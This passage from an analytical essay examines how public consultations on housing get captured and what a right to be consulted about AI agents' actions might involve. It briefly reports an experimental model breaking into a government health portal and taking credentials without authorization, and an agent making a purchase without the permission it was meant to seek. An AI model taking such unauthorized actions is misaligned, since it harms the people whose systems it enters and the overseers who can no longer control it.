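The fifty buildings would cost 2,000 neighbors $5,000 each. But if the plan doesn't fix the sites, and the city's 20,000 homeowners are all equally likely to end up beside one, each has a one-in-ten chance of that loss, and commenting is worth $25 to them. The renter then has more reason to take part than the owner, whereas at the project hearing the owner had more. If commenting costs $100, neither has enough reason to do it.

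Turnout is indeed low in Britain. The Royal Town Planning Institute, the professional body for planners, collected figures on written responses to consultations on local plans, which determine where new homes, schools and roads will go. *RTPI Warns Low Public Participation in Local Plan Consultations Could Undermine Planning* (Orwell, 2026) reports that responses amounted to 0.56% of the local population. The institute used the average where a council had consulted several times on its plan, and it found usable figures for nearly 74% of planning authorities.

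That is still several times the share of California voters who speak at a council meeting in a given year. The two aren't strictly comparable, since writing a letter is easier than attending a meeting, and one organization or resident may send several responses. The British figure also doesn't show who responded or what they wanted. More than 99% of residents apparently send nothing, even though a plan can decide the future of thousands of homes.

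Part of the reason is that many people don't know how to get involved in planning. In an earlier survey for the institute, a third of the British public said they didn't, and 39% thought taking part would make no difference. People are much more likely to take part in a vote, as the English referendums on neighborhood plans showed, though those plans covered much smaller areas.

The people who comment on plans are also probably less balanced than the example implies. Homeowners may worry about a one-in-ten risk more than its average cost suggests. And Newton heard from supporters of density mainly in the focus groups it had recruited, even though the subject was citywide zoning. Moving the debate to the plan probably improves people's incentives, but a city may still have to seek out the people it isn't hearing from.

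### Capturing the written rules

When rules replace hearings, influencing the rules matters more. An owner who gets the town to limit a whole district to houses stops every apartment building there until the zoning changes, whereas winning at a hearing stops only one. By-right approval would then guarantee quick permits only for houses. Organized opponents have good reason to shift their efforts from hearings to the zoning code, and a height limit attracts less attention than a vote to reject homes.

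State legislatures have tried to prevent this by setting minimum standards. California's SB 79, passed in 2025, requires cities to allow apartments within half a mile of major transit stops. It also lets a city substitute its own plan with the same total capacity, and exclude certain areas for seven years. *A Deep Dive into San Francisco’s Illegal Efforts to Evade State Law* (2026), by the pro-housing group San Francisco YIMBY, accuses the city of stretching these exceptions beyond what the law allows. The accusation comes from one side of a political fight, but the exceptions do give a reluctant city possible ways to avoid the requirement.

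Rules can also allow many homes that nobody will build. San Francisco's plan for taller buildings was meant to add as many as 36,000 homes, but an analysis reported by the California Planning and Development Report projected about half that number by 2045 because of high costs and a weak market. A town could exploit this by zoning for apartments only where land is too expensive or awkward to develop. To check whether a by-right law is working, a state has to count the homes built as well as the homes allowed.

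### Texas raises the bar for objectors

Some American landowners can do more than speak against a nearby rezoning. They can file a protest petition, and the council then needs a larger majority to approve the rezoning. This formal power dates back to the model zoning law of 1924.

If the owners of 20% of the land within 200 feet of a proposed rezoning in Texas signed a petition against it, the city council needed a three-quarters vote to approve it. Austin's council has eleven members, so after a valid petition, three could defeat a rezoning that the other eight supported. Owners in Austin also used the petition against a rewrite of the whole city's zoning code, which the council had backed 7–4. A judge ruled in 2020 that they had the right to do so, and an appeals court agreed in 2022.

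House Bill 24, which took effect on September 1, 2025, raised the petition threshold to 60% of the nearby land for rezonings that mainly allow more housing. Even if objectors reach it, a simple majority of the council can approve the change. Landowners also can no longer use a petition to block a citywide change that allows more homes.

The reform keeps the hearing, and the same people are likely to attend, but it changes how easily a minority of them can overrule a majority of elected councilors. It doesn't make the petition a fairer measure of opinion. Signatures still count by area of land, so a tenant's signature counts for nothing, and the owner of one large lot can outweigh the owners of a row of small houses.

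A rezoning approved in late 2025 would rarely have led to a finished building within a year, so the law's effect on the housing supply will take time to appear. Comparing the number of petitions before and after the law wouldn't capture that effect, since some developers must have avoided sites where they expected a petition.

### New York City changes who has the last word

In New York, the city council usually had the final vote on a rezoning, and by custom it deferred to the member whose district contained the site. On November 4, 2025, voters approved three changes to the city charter that weaken this custom.

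One measure creates faster approval routes for affordable housing, including in the twelve districts that have built the least of it. Another gives the final decision on many modest housing projects to the City Planning Commission instead of the council. The third creates an appeals board of the mayor, the council speaker and the local borough president. If the council rejects or cuts back a project with affordable housing, two of the three can reverse its decision.

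Residents can still speak at hearings held by neighborhood boards, which continue to review these projects. But the people with the final say now answer to a whole borough or the whole city. The research on ward elections gives some reason to expect more housing as a result, because towns permitted fewer homes after they gave each neighborhood its own council member. New York may not gain as much as those towns lost, since it still elects its council by district and many rezonings remain outside the new procedures.

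The appeals board may have most of its effect without hearing many cases. A council member who expects to be overruled has less reason to demand a smaller building, and a developer who used to avoid a hostile district may now look for a site there. Council leaders objected that members would lose the leverage they use to win cheaper apartments and other benefits for their neighborhoods. Residents' lawyers in Miami had made a similar complaint about by-right approval.

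In the same election, New Yorkers rejected a proposal to move city elections to presidential years. Ornstein's findings suggest that the move would have made homeowners a smaller share of voters. New York's reforms therefore broaden the constituency behind some decisions without changing who votes in council elections.

### Residents chosen by lottery

None of the reforms described so far makes the people who speak more representative of the people a decision affects. Toronto tried to do this directly. In 2015 its planning department wrote to about 12,000 randomly chosen households, and around 500 people volunteered for a new Planning Review Panel. The organizers drew 28 of them by lot to match the city's population on traits such as age, sex, neighborhood and whether they owned or rented. The members met on Saturdays over two years, learned about planning from city staff and other experts,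 and advised the department. A second panel followed in 2017.

The selection changes why people take part. Nobody on the panel was there because of a building proposed next door, and renters had seats in proportion to their numbers, even if each had little at stake in any one project. Members also had time to learn the arguments, unlike residents answering a survey.

The panel wasn't a random sample, however. Only about 4% of the households produced a volunteer, and people willing to give up that many Saturdays are probably more interested in city government than their neighbors are. Matching the panel to the census can't correct for that. The panel was also small. If a city were evenly split on a question, a random sample of 28 residents would still divide 18 to 10 or more unevenly nearly one time in five. The reasons members of such a small panel give are therefore more useful than its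 vote totals.

Toronto's panel advised mainly on citywide plans and guidelines, and planners were free to ignore its advice. It couldn't approve or refuse buildings, so the number of permits or homes can't show whether it worked. Giving such a panel the final decision on projects would be a much bigger step, and would give developers and neighbors a reason to lobby its members.

The lottery also used Toronto addresses, so it could pick a renter who was struggling to stay in the city but not a family living elsewhere because they hadn't found an apartment in Toronto.

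## What would a right to be consulted about an AI agent's actions be?

Neighbors have time to object to a building because developers need months to plan it and longer to build it. Many smaller decisions also take a while to carry out, and the people they affect often hear of them before anything changes. AI agents shorten the time between a decision and its effects. An AI agent is a system that does a task itself once instructed, for example by sending messages, changing records or placing orders. Its principal is the person or organization whose instructions it carries out.

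An AI-executed action is one that an AI agent takes on its principal's instructions, such as changing a service or signing a contract. A consultation right would entitle the people affected to hear about the action and respond before the agent took it.

### Why speed matters

Suppose the director of a city bus agency decides to end Sunday evening service on one route. If people carry out the order, it takes about six weeks for a planner to redraw the timetable, a manager to change the drivers' shifts and someone to replace the signs. In that time, the planner might point out that nurses take the 9:40 bus home from the hospital. A driver might tell passengers, who could complain to a city councilor before the service ends.

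An AI agent with access to the agency's systems could make nearly all these changes in ten minutes, and the nurses wouldn't find out until they were at the bus stop. The agent would have done exactly what the director asked, so making agents more obedient wouldn't help the nurses.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a related argument about much graver acts. People who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and they can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do that work instead, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such people need, and to refuse to help them.

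Refusing to cancel the bus would be the wrong remedy, because the director is entitled to cancel it. An agent that blocked lawful orders it disliked would be taking over her job. Under a consultation right, the agent would only wait while passengers gave their views, and a person could still make the decision.

For less extreme cases, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. A contractor can leave many of the neighbors' other concerns to the town, which holds any hearing, but AI agents generally have no equivalent body to rely on. Outsiders can't instruct Claude, although Anthropic wants it to weigh harm to them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and users, in that order of precedence.

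Slowness was never a dependable protection, though. Agencies have always been able to cut a service without telling anyone, and staff who see a problem may keep quiet. Slowness also delays changes people want, such as an extra bus. An agent might even detect the nurses in the ticket data before a planner did. But passengers would still have no chance to complain before they lost the bus, and that chance shouldn't depend on whether a driver happens to tell them.

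### Actions nobody ordered

Consultation can only cover actions that someone plans. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, during internal training. It ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached medical records. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had no authorization for what they did. The company couldn't have consulted the Australian government about a break-in it hadn't planned.

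Victims of such an action need the developer to contain its models and to tell them promptly when containment fails. The model entered the portal on June 18, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The Australian government has since begun reviewing what AI companies should have to report.

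Some of an agent's actions are authorized only in general terms. If the bus director tells the agent to save $200,000 a year and it decides to cut Sunday service, she has approved the saving without choosing the cut. Anthropic generally holds what Claude does on its own judgment to a higher standard than what someone explicitly asks it to do. A consultation right would have to cover the agent's own choices too, or principals could avoid consultation by giving vague instructions.

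### Five choices

A law creating a consultation right would have to specify who counts as affected, what triggers the right, how long people have to respond, whether their response binds the principal, and who makes the final decision. Massachusetts law specifies all five for special permits, including who gets a letter and how much notice the town must give.

The bus agency has no list like the property tax list that identifies abutters, but it could have its agent message everyone whose travel card shows a Sunday evening trip in the past year. That would be cheap, but it would miss passengers who pay cash and people who would take a job at the hospital if they could get home from it. It would also require the agency to keep records of where people travel. If the savings paid for a morning bus across town, that bus's future passengers would be absent beneficiaries, whom no travel record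 could identify.

Some people affected by an agent's actions should probably have no say in them. A bakery loses money when a café's agent switches to a cheaper supplier, but few people would argue that the café should have to consult the bakery first. The case for consultation is stronger when people can't easily go elsewhere, as with public services, employers and landlords.

It is difficult to decide which actions should trigger consultation because agents take so many. The bus agency's agent might make 2,000 changes a day, most of them as small as sending a spare bus to another depot. Nobody would read notices about all of these, so the right needs a threshold. US transit law already has one for service cuts. Agencies that receive certain federal grants must have a process for public comment before they raise fares or make a major reduction in service, and they generally define "major"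 themselves. This duty applies whether a planner or an AI agent makes the cut, but ending Sunday evening service on one route might not count as major.

A principal could also divide a large cut into twenty small ones that each fall below the threshold. An agent could do this more easily than a human planner, so the law would have to add up related changes over a period such as a year. The law would also have to specify when consultation happens. If the order is to save $200,000, passengers have nothing specific to comment on until the agent has worked out how, so the agent would have to show them its plan before acting on it.

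Two weeks might be a reasonable time to wait before ending the bus service. If ending it saves $3,000 a week, the delay costs the agency $6,000. But an agent that blocks a stolen bank card has to act immediately, so the cardholder can object only afterward. Hearing people afterward works best for actions that are easy to undo, such as ending the bus service, which the agency could restore within days. It works less well for demolishing a house, which can't be undone.

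Passengers could have a right only to comment, a right to written reasons if the agency rejects their comments, or a veto. A veto would let them keep the bus at everyone else's expense. A right only to comment would leave the director free to proceed, but if every objection extended the waiting period, passengers could in effect veto the decision by delaying it.

If the answer doesn't bind the principal, someone still has to weigh it. The director knows the budget but may already have made up her mind. An outside official would be more impartial but slower and more expensive. Leaving the choice to the agent would be quick, but an AI system trained by a company that answers to no one in the city would then decide which buses run. Giving the agent the clerical work, such as sorting the replies and pausing until the director has read them, would be safer.

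### What the law already requires

No jurisdiction appears to give people a right to be consulted about a single action simply because an AI agent will carry it out. Older consultation duties still apply when an agent does the work. A Massachusetts town can't skip the hearing on a special permit by having software issue it. Employers in the European Union must consult workers' representatives before mass layoffs, even if an agent writes the layoff letters.

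European rules on data, AI and workplace technology come closer to the subject, but they mostly concern an organization's adoption of a system:

| Rule | Who has a role | Trigger | Time to respond | Is the answer binding? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose data the organization would use, or their representatives | A plan to use personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk | None set | No | The organization |
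| AI Act, Article 27 | No right for the people affected | First use of certain high-risk AI systems | None | No | The organization |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives, who have a right to be told | Use of a high-risk AI system at work | None | No | The employer |
| German works council law | Elected employee representatives | Introduction or use of technology that can monitor employees | No fixed limit | Yes | Employer and council together, or an arbitration panel |

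The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organization to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that could seriously harm people's rights. Under Article 35(9), the organization must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", as long as doing so doesn't compromise commercial interests, public interests or security. The organization therefore has considerable room to decide that asking would be inappropriate.

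Utrecht University's guide for researchers, *Obtaining, Consulting, and Dealing with Data Subjects’ Views of the Processing*, illustrates how an organization might use that discretion. Ordering a pizza or organizing a conference usually involves using data in ways people expect, so consulting them would achieve little. Consultation is more likely to be warranted when the subject is controversial or the use of data would surprise people.

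This would help the bus passengers only by accident. If the agency's agent analyzed their travel cards, the agency might have to ask them about its use of the data, but not about the 9:40 bus. Passengers who pay cash would have no claim to be asked, because the agent would not be using their data.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer alone makes about an individual and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. That person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. But the article protects the person the decision is about, usually after the computer has made it, so it doesn't entitle a group of passengers to hear about a timetable change in advance.

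Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them (European Commission, *Article 27*). The article doesn't require them to consult those groups. Recital 96, an explanatory passage that creates no duty, suggests only that they could involve the groups' representatives.

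The law firm Freshfields says an organization must complete the assessment before it first uses the system and update it when relevant facts change. One assessment could therefore cover thousands of later decisions. Article 26(7) similarly requires employers introducing a high-risk system in the workplace to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it, but employers don't have to wait for a reply.

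Neither article applies yet to most of the systems concerned. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed the part of the AI Act that contains them. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, managing workers, credit and public benefits, the new date is December 2, 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*).

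### A stronger right in German workplaces

German employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts have read this to include any technology capable of such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

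An employer would almost certainly need the works council's agreement to use an AI agent that assigned drivers' shifts and recorded how they performed. It might not need agreement for an agent that gave it no information about the staff. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it.

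German law also includes a right to be consulted about single actions. Under section 102 of the same act, an employer must consult the works council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. For an ordinary dismissal, the council has one week to raise concerns. The employer can still go ahead, although an objection on certain grounds may let the employee keep working while a court considers the case. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it would apply if an agent prepared the dismissal. It has a clear trigger, a short deadline and a known body to consult, all of which would be hard to provide for bus passengers.

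A right as strong as the one over monitoring technology would not necessarily discourage investment. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence on codetermination, workers' formal role in running companies. Studies of individual firms and workers pointed to no effect or small positive effects. The economists also examined national economies after codetermination reforms between the 1960s and 2010s, and found no effect on overall economic outcomes or on relations between workers and employers.

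The best evidence on investment comes from seats on company boards. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring new corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give worker representatives a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Older corporations had to keep their worker representatives, so researchers could compare companies founded before and after the change. Those with worker representatives accumulated more capital, according to *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study. One would expect the opposite if workers used their seats to demand higher pay at the expense of investment.

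These results are reassuring about board seats, but a third of the votes on a board can't stop a decision. One explanation Jäger and colleagues offer for the small effects is that codetermination laws give workers little authority, so the findings may show only that weak rights do little harm. They don't isolate the effect of the works council's stronger power over monitoring technology, or measure how long that power delays new software. Works councils also represent people who depend on the employer's survival and lose something if a useful investment is blocked, whereas bus passengers would have less reason to worry about the agency's budget.

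### Asking the public about a model's rules

AI companies have tried consulting people about the rules a model follows, much as Montana consults residents about a city's plan before anyone proposes a building. In principle, one such consultation could affect every action the model later takes.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers recruited them through a survey company to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools didn't allow matching by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that screening had produced poor data.

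Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The scoring method softened this. Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and each statement's score was the product of its approval rates in the different groups:

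score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The software found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one liked a statement, about 72% of all participants would approve of it. But its score would be only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and it would fail because the cutoff was about 0.72. Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to detect them as a group. People with disabilities, for example, might be spread across both groups.

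The final constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. They performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. That model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for the much longer constitution of January 2026, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

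OpenAI ran a similar exercise for its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, and explained the ranking. An OpenAI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

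That figure may overstate how well the written rules matched people's wishes. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which could have influenced how it applied the rules. Participants disagreed with its rankings mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the reviewers clarified the rules on political content but declined to allow erotica or political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had reasons that participants weren't asked to consider, such as the danger of large-scale political manipulation. It didn't check with participants that its final proposals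 reflected what they had meant.

Both exercises dealt with what a chatbot should write. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no means of reporting anything. An agent with an email account could report people, including many who never use the agent.

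## Would consultation over AI actions be captured in the same way?

Nobody appears to have studied who would respond if people had a right to be consulted about an AI agent's actions, or what they would ask for. Any answer is therefore an inference from settings where people already have a right to comment, mainly housing hearings and federal rulemaking.

The closest thing to a direct study, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), examines whether people can object at all. It covers 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. In 30 of them, an agent's actions could clearly affect people other than its user. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and have someone review it, and that was a general paper on designing AI systems that people can contest. A single person classified the documents, which the researchers had chosen for their detail,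 and companies may have complaint procedures they don't publish. Still, people affected by an agent currently seem more likely to have no way to object than to capture the process for objecting.

### Six conditions

The housing research suggests six conditions that help a group capture a consultation:

1. A few people bear large losses while many people share small gains, like the neighbors and renters in the example of the 100-unit building.
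2. Nobody can yet name the people who would benefit, such as the building's future residents.
3. Taking part costs time, which keeps away people with little at stake.
4. Delay alone hurts whoever made the proposal, as carrying costs hurt a developer.
5. The people who decide answer to the people who turn up, for example because the objectors vote in a councilor's district.
6. The same people return often and learn how the procedure works, like the regulars at California's council meetings.

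The evidence for some of these conditions is better than for others. Delay clearly costs developers money, but the time it takes to attend hearings may matter less than it seems, since moving them online in Massachusetts hardly changed who spoke. No one has tested how many of the conditions must be present for capture to happen.

How far they apply to AI agents depends on the action. In three hypothetical cases, a city's agent redraws the bus routes overnight to save 10%, a company's agent dismisses 40 workers, and a third agent makes thousands of small purchases a day for a group of public hospitals.

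| Condition | Bus routes | Dismissals | Small purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large losses for a few, small gains for many | Yes | Large losses, but the company gets most of the gain | No, each purchase matters little to anyone |
| Beneficiaries unknown | Some of them | Few of them | Some of them |
| Taking part costs time | Yes | Yes, but little compared with a job | Yes, more than a purchase is worth |
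| Delay hurts the proposer | Somewhat | Somewhat | A lot |
| Decider answers to those present | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Same people return | Probably | Only through a union or works council | Yes, the suppliers |

### The bus routes

The bus case is the closest to housing. Say the agency spends $40 million a year, so the new routes save $4 million, which the city returns to its 100,000 taxpayers at $40 each. Two thousand riders lose a nearby stop, which costs each $300 a year in extra walking and waiting. If responding takes $10 worth of time and has a 5% chance of changing the plan, the expected benefit of responding is $15 for a rider and $2 for a taxpayer. So only the riders respond, although the savings are more than six times their total losses.

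If the city spent the savings on new routes instead, some of the benefit would go to people who don't take the bus yet. The council members who fund the agency may also each represent a single district, and riders' groups would probably take part every time the routes changed.

Delay would give opponents less power than it does in housing because the agency has no investors who might pull out, though each week of waiting costs the city about $77,000 in savings. More analysis, which was expensive for the developer in Cambridge, would cost the agency little, since an AI agent could compare a hundred alternative timetables in an afternoon.

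The agency might instead make too many concessions because each one is easy to make. If restoring a stop costs $20,000 a year and the agent restores one for every group that complains, fifty concessions would use up a quarter of the savings. Riders who work nights or don't read agency notices would probably get none of them.

Who objects also matters. Bus riders are generally poorer than the homeowners who speak at housing hearings, and a city could reasonably care more about a cleaner losing $300 than about several taxpayers gaining $40 each. A consultation biased toward riders might be fairer than one biased toward homeowners, even if the same conditions produced both biases.

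Because changes to bus routes are easy to reverse, the agency could also run the new routes for three months and then ask people what they think. By then, the passengers with faster journeys would know they had benefited and would have something to lose.

### The dismissals

The 40 workers have more at stake than any neighbor of an apartment building, and the company knows all their names. If the company consulted them, nearly all would probably respond. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that when an AI system harms identifiable people, those people usually start the challenge themselves, while public-interest groups can act for larger populations when the harm is diffuse.

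But the workers would have little influence over the decision. The manager answers to the company's owners, who want the savings, not to the workers. Dismissed workers also can't return next year with more experience, although a union or works council can. Delay gives the workers some leverage, since each extra week costs the company $48,000 in wages, at $1,200 per worker. But the company gets work in return and can plan around a fixed notice period.

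The greater risk is that the company will ignore them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that 32% of AI practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people in its development. The study concerns the design of AI systems rather than layoffs, but it suggests that companies seldom consult people who don't matter to their revenue.

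AI could also make an empty consultation look more convincing. An agent could reply courteously to each worker within seconds, mentioning details from the worker's message, even if no manager had read the message. Bus passengers could receive similar replies, but they could then complain to a councilor.

Capture is still possible where employees have real power. A strong works council might save the 40 permanent jobs at the expense of temporary staff, or of applicants the company would have hired for other work. Those applicants would have benefited but had no say, like the future residents of a blocked building. A right only to comment is unlikely to give employees that power.

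### Thousands of purchases

Suppose the hospitals' agent makes 5,000 purchases a day, averaging $20 each. If it had to notify five rival suppliers about each one, it would send 25,000 notices a day. At a minute per notice, reading them would occupy more than 50 people full time. A supplier that would have earned $4 on a sale has no reason to pay anyone to read the notices.

Suppliers with their own AI agents would be the most likely to respond. If every objection delayed a purchase by a day, a large supplier could automatically object to each order it lost, with almost no effort. Consultation on each purchase would then mostly help suppliers obstruct their competitors.

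Even the person an agent works for may not want to approve every purchase. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but a reporter said it made a purchase without asking. Asking for permission constantly would prevent such mistakes but also remove much of the reason for having an agent.

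Small purchases can still add up to a lot of harm. If the agent moves all its vegetable orders from local farms to a national distributor, a farm may close, although no single order was worth a consultation. The better time to consult is when the hospitals set the agent's standing rules, such as which suppliers qualify and how much weight to give price, delivery time and local jobs. The farm and the distributor would then each have thousands of dollars at stake and a reason to respond, though the distributor can also afford lawyers.

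### What federal rulemaking adds

US agencies have consulted the public on general rules for decades, and the people who respond don't behave like the speakers at housing hearings. *Public Pressure* (Judge-Lord) examines comments on the federal website regulations.gov from 2005 to 2020. Agencies invited comments in 42,426 rulemakings. Organized campaigns targeted only 816, but those received 99% of the roughly 58 million comments, nearly all of them form letters. Over a third of proposed rules received no comments at all. One hundred organizations, led by national environmental groups, generated at least three quarters of all comments.

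Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported the rules proposed under President Obama and opposed those proposed under President Trump, because the groups with the largest campaigns mostly leaned left. A right to comment therefore doesn't always favor people who want to stop something.

The difference from housing probably has to do with organization. Someone who would benefit slightly from cleaner air has little reason to read a proposed rule, but an environmental group with a large mailing list can ask such people for a signature that takes two minutes. That effort makes sense for a national rule, but one apartment building is usually too small to interest a national group, and new bus routes in one city might be too.

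These campaigns bring in many more people but may not change many rules. In a companion study, *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found little evidence that the campaigns directly made lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, but those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. The result is hard to interpret because groups may decide whether to campaign based on how likely they think they are to win.

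Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, searched 88,925 comments on five climate and energy proposals for technical terms. Large organizations covered many subjects in detail, while most individuals sent form letters, of which there were fewer than ten. Holm and Goodwin think many organizations were "packing the record", or raising every argument they might later need in court. Judges generally fault an agency for failing to answer technical arguments, not for overlooking someone's account of daily life, so agencies have more reason to focus on comments written by experts.

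The study is limited as evidence of capture. Holm and Goodwin chose the five rules to cover a range of subjects, not at random, and counting terms shows what people discussed but not whether officials did what they asked. A list of technical terms also picks up expertise better than it picks up, for example, a cyclist's experience of traffic.

These studies suggest that who captures a consultation depends on the procedure. A hearing about one building favors people who live nearby and feel strongly, while written comments on a national rule favor organizations with experts, lawyers and mailing lists. A consultation on the hospitals' purchasing rules would probably be closer to rulemaking. Suppliers would send detailed comments, and most of the patients who eat the food would send nothing.

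AI may help some of the people who now stay silent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could let citizens without resources take part meaningfully in rulemaking, but warns that richer parties will buy better systems and use them more skillfully. It recommends comparing this risk with the present, when sophisticated parties already dominate. By that standard, AI could be worth using even if it left participation very unequal.

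Officials can also avoid consultation altogether. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) found that six federal science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of Trump's second term, 182 of them without public notice and comment. The law permits some exceptions, but Minovi accuses the administration of evading its duty in many cases. An agency might be even more tempted to skip consultation if its AI agent could act overnight, because the change would be in place before anyone could go to court.

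### Agents that bargain for everyone

A more ambitious idea, proposed in Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, is to give everyone an AI agent that negotiates on their behalf. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could make a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected and reaching an agreement usually costs too much. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could reduce those costs to almost nothing.

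In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighborhood. The homeowners' agents form a bargaining club, and each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. If the developer accepts, the building goes ahead and the owners receive the money.

In the 100-unit example, the cost of taking part might fall from $100 to a few cents, so even a renter with an expected benefit of $1.50 would have reason to join. Each of the 10,000 households searching for a home could offer up to $30 for its 1-in-100 chance of gaining $3,000.

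Obadia (2026) describes a research program at ARIA, a British government research agency, on AI agents that would negotiate for people and verify the resulting agreements. Whether such agents would prevent capture depends on the rights people start with and whether they gain by holding out for more money.

Krier acknowledges that someone has to decide who holds which rights before bargaining begins. If the riders have a right to their bus stops, the city must pay them at least $600,000 to move the stops. If the city has the right to move the stops, the riders would have to pay it at least the $4 million it would save, which is far more than their combined losses. The routes change either way, but the riders get compensation only if they hold the right.

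The stakes are higher for the 40 workers. If the company can dismiss them freely, their agents might have to start by offering to accept lower wages, but if it needs their consent, its agent would have to start by offering them money to leave.

Krier would begin with the rights that existing law recognizes and let democratic politics change them. This is reasonable, but it leaves much of the original problem in place, because residents of a wealthy suburb could still vote themselves a right to block apartments. The agents of people who wanted to move there would then have to buy back the opportunities those people had lost.

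### Does holding out pay?

Krier argues that owners in a bargaining club wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. An inflated claim shouldn't increase the claimant's payment, and it could prevent the deal. Whether this is true depends on how the software sets the price.

Suppose each of the 40 neighbors would really accept $5,000, and the developer would pay up to $10,000 each. If the price has to satisfy everyone, the highest claim sets it. A neighbor who claims $9,000 raises the payment to all 40 by $4,000, and the deal still goes through. If the software instead adds up the claims and divides the total equally, the same exaggeration raises each payment by only $100. But a neighbor who really needed $9,000 would get $5,100 and be worse off.

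If the developer has to name a price before seeing any claims, the neighbors have no reason to exaggerate, but the developer has a reason to offer too little. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. When only the buyer knows what a sale is worth to the buyer, only the seller knows what it is worth to the seller, and it is uncertain whether the sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money. Buyers and sellers who negotiate through faster agents still have a reason to conceal what a deal is worth to them.

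Krier adds two measures against people who hold out. One is a tax on the amount they claim. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a year, someone who demanded $10 million would owe $200,000 a year, which should discourage bluffing. But a disabled rider who honestly claimed that an accessible bus stop was worth $200,000 to them would also owe $4,000 a year.

The other measure makes anyone who vetoes a project repay what everyone else loses. If the 40 neighbors blocked the building, they would owe $900,000, so each would pay $22,500 to avoid a $5,000 loss. Few would do it, and the developer, knowing this, could offer them almost nothing. Their right to be paid would then be worth very little. The measure would stop holdouts largely by taking away the right that Krier's bargaining club was meant to protect.

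Someone would also have to calculate the $900,000. Renters' agents would have as much reason to exaggerate the building's benefits as neighbors' agents would to exaggerate its harm.

### Who speaks for people without an agent?

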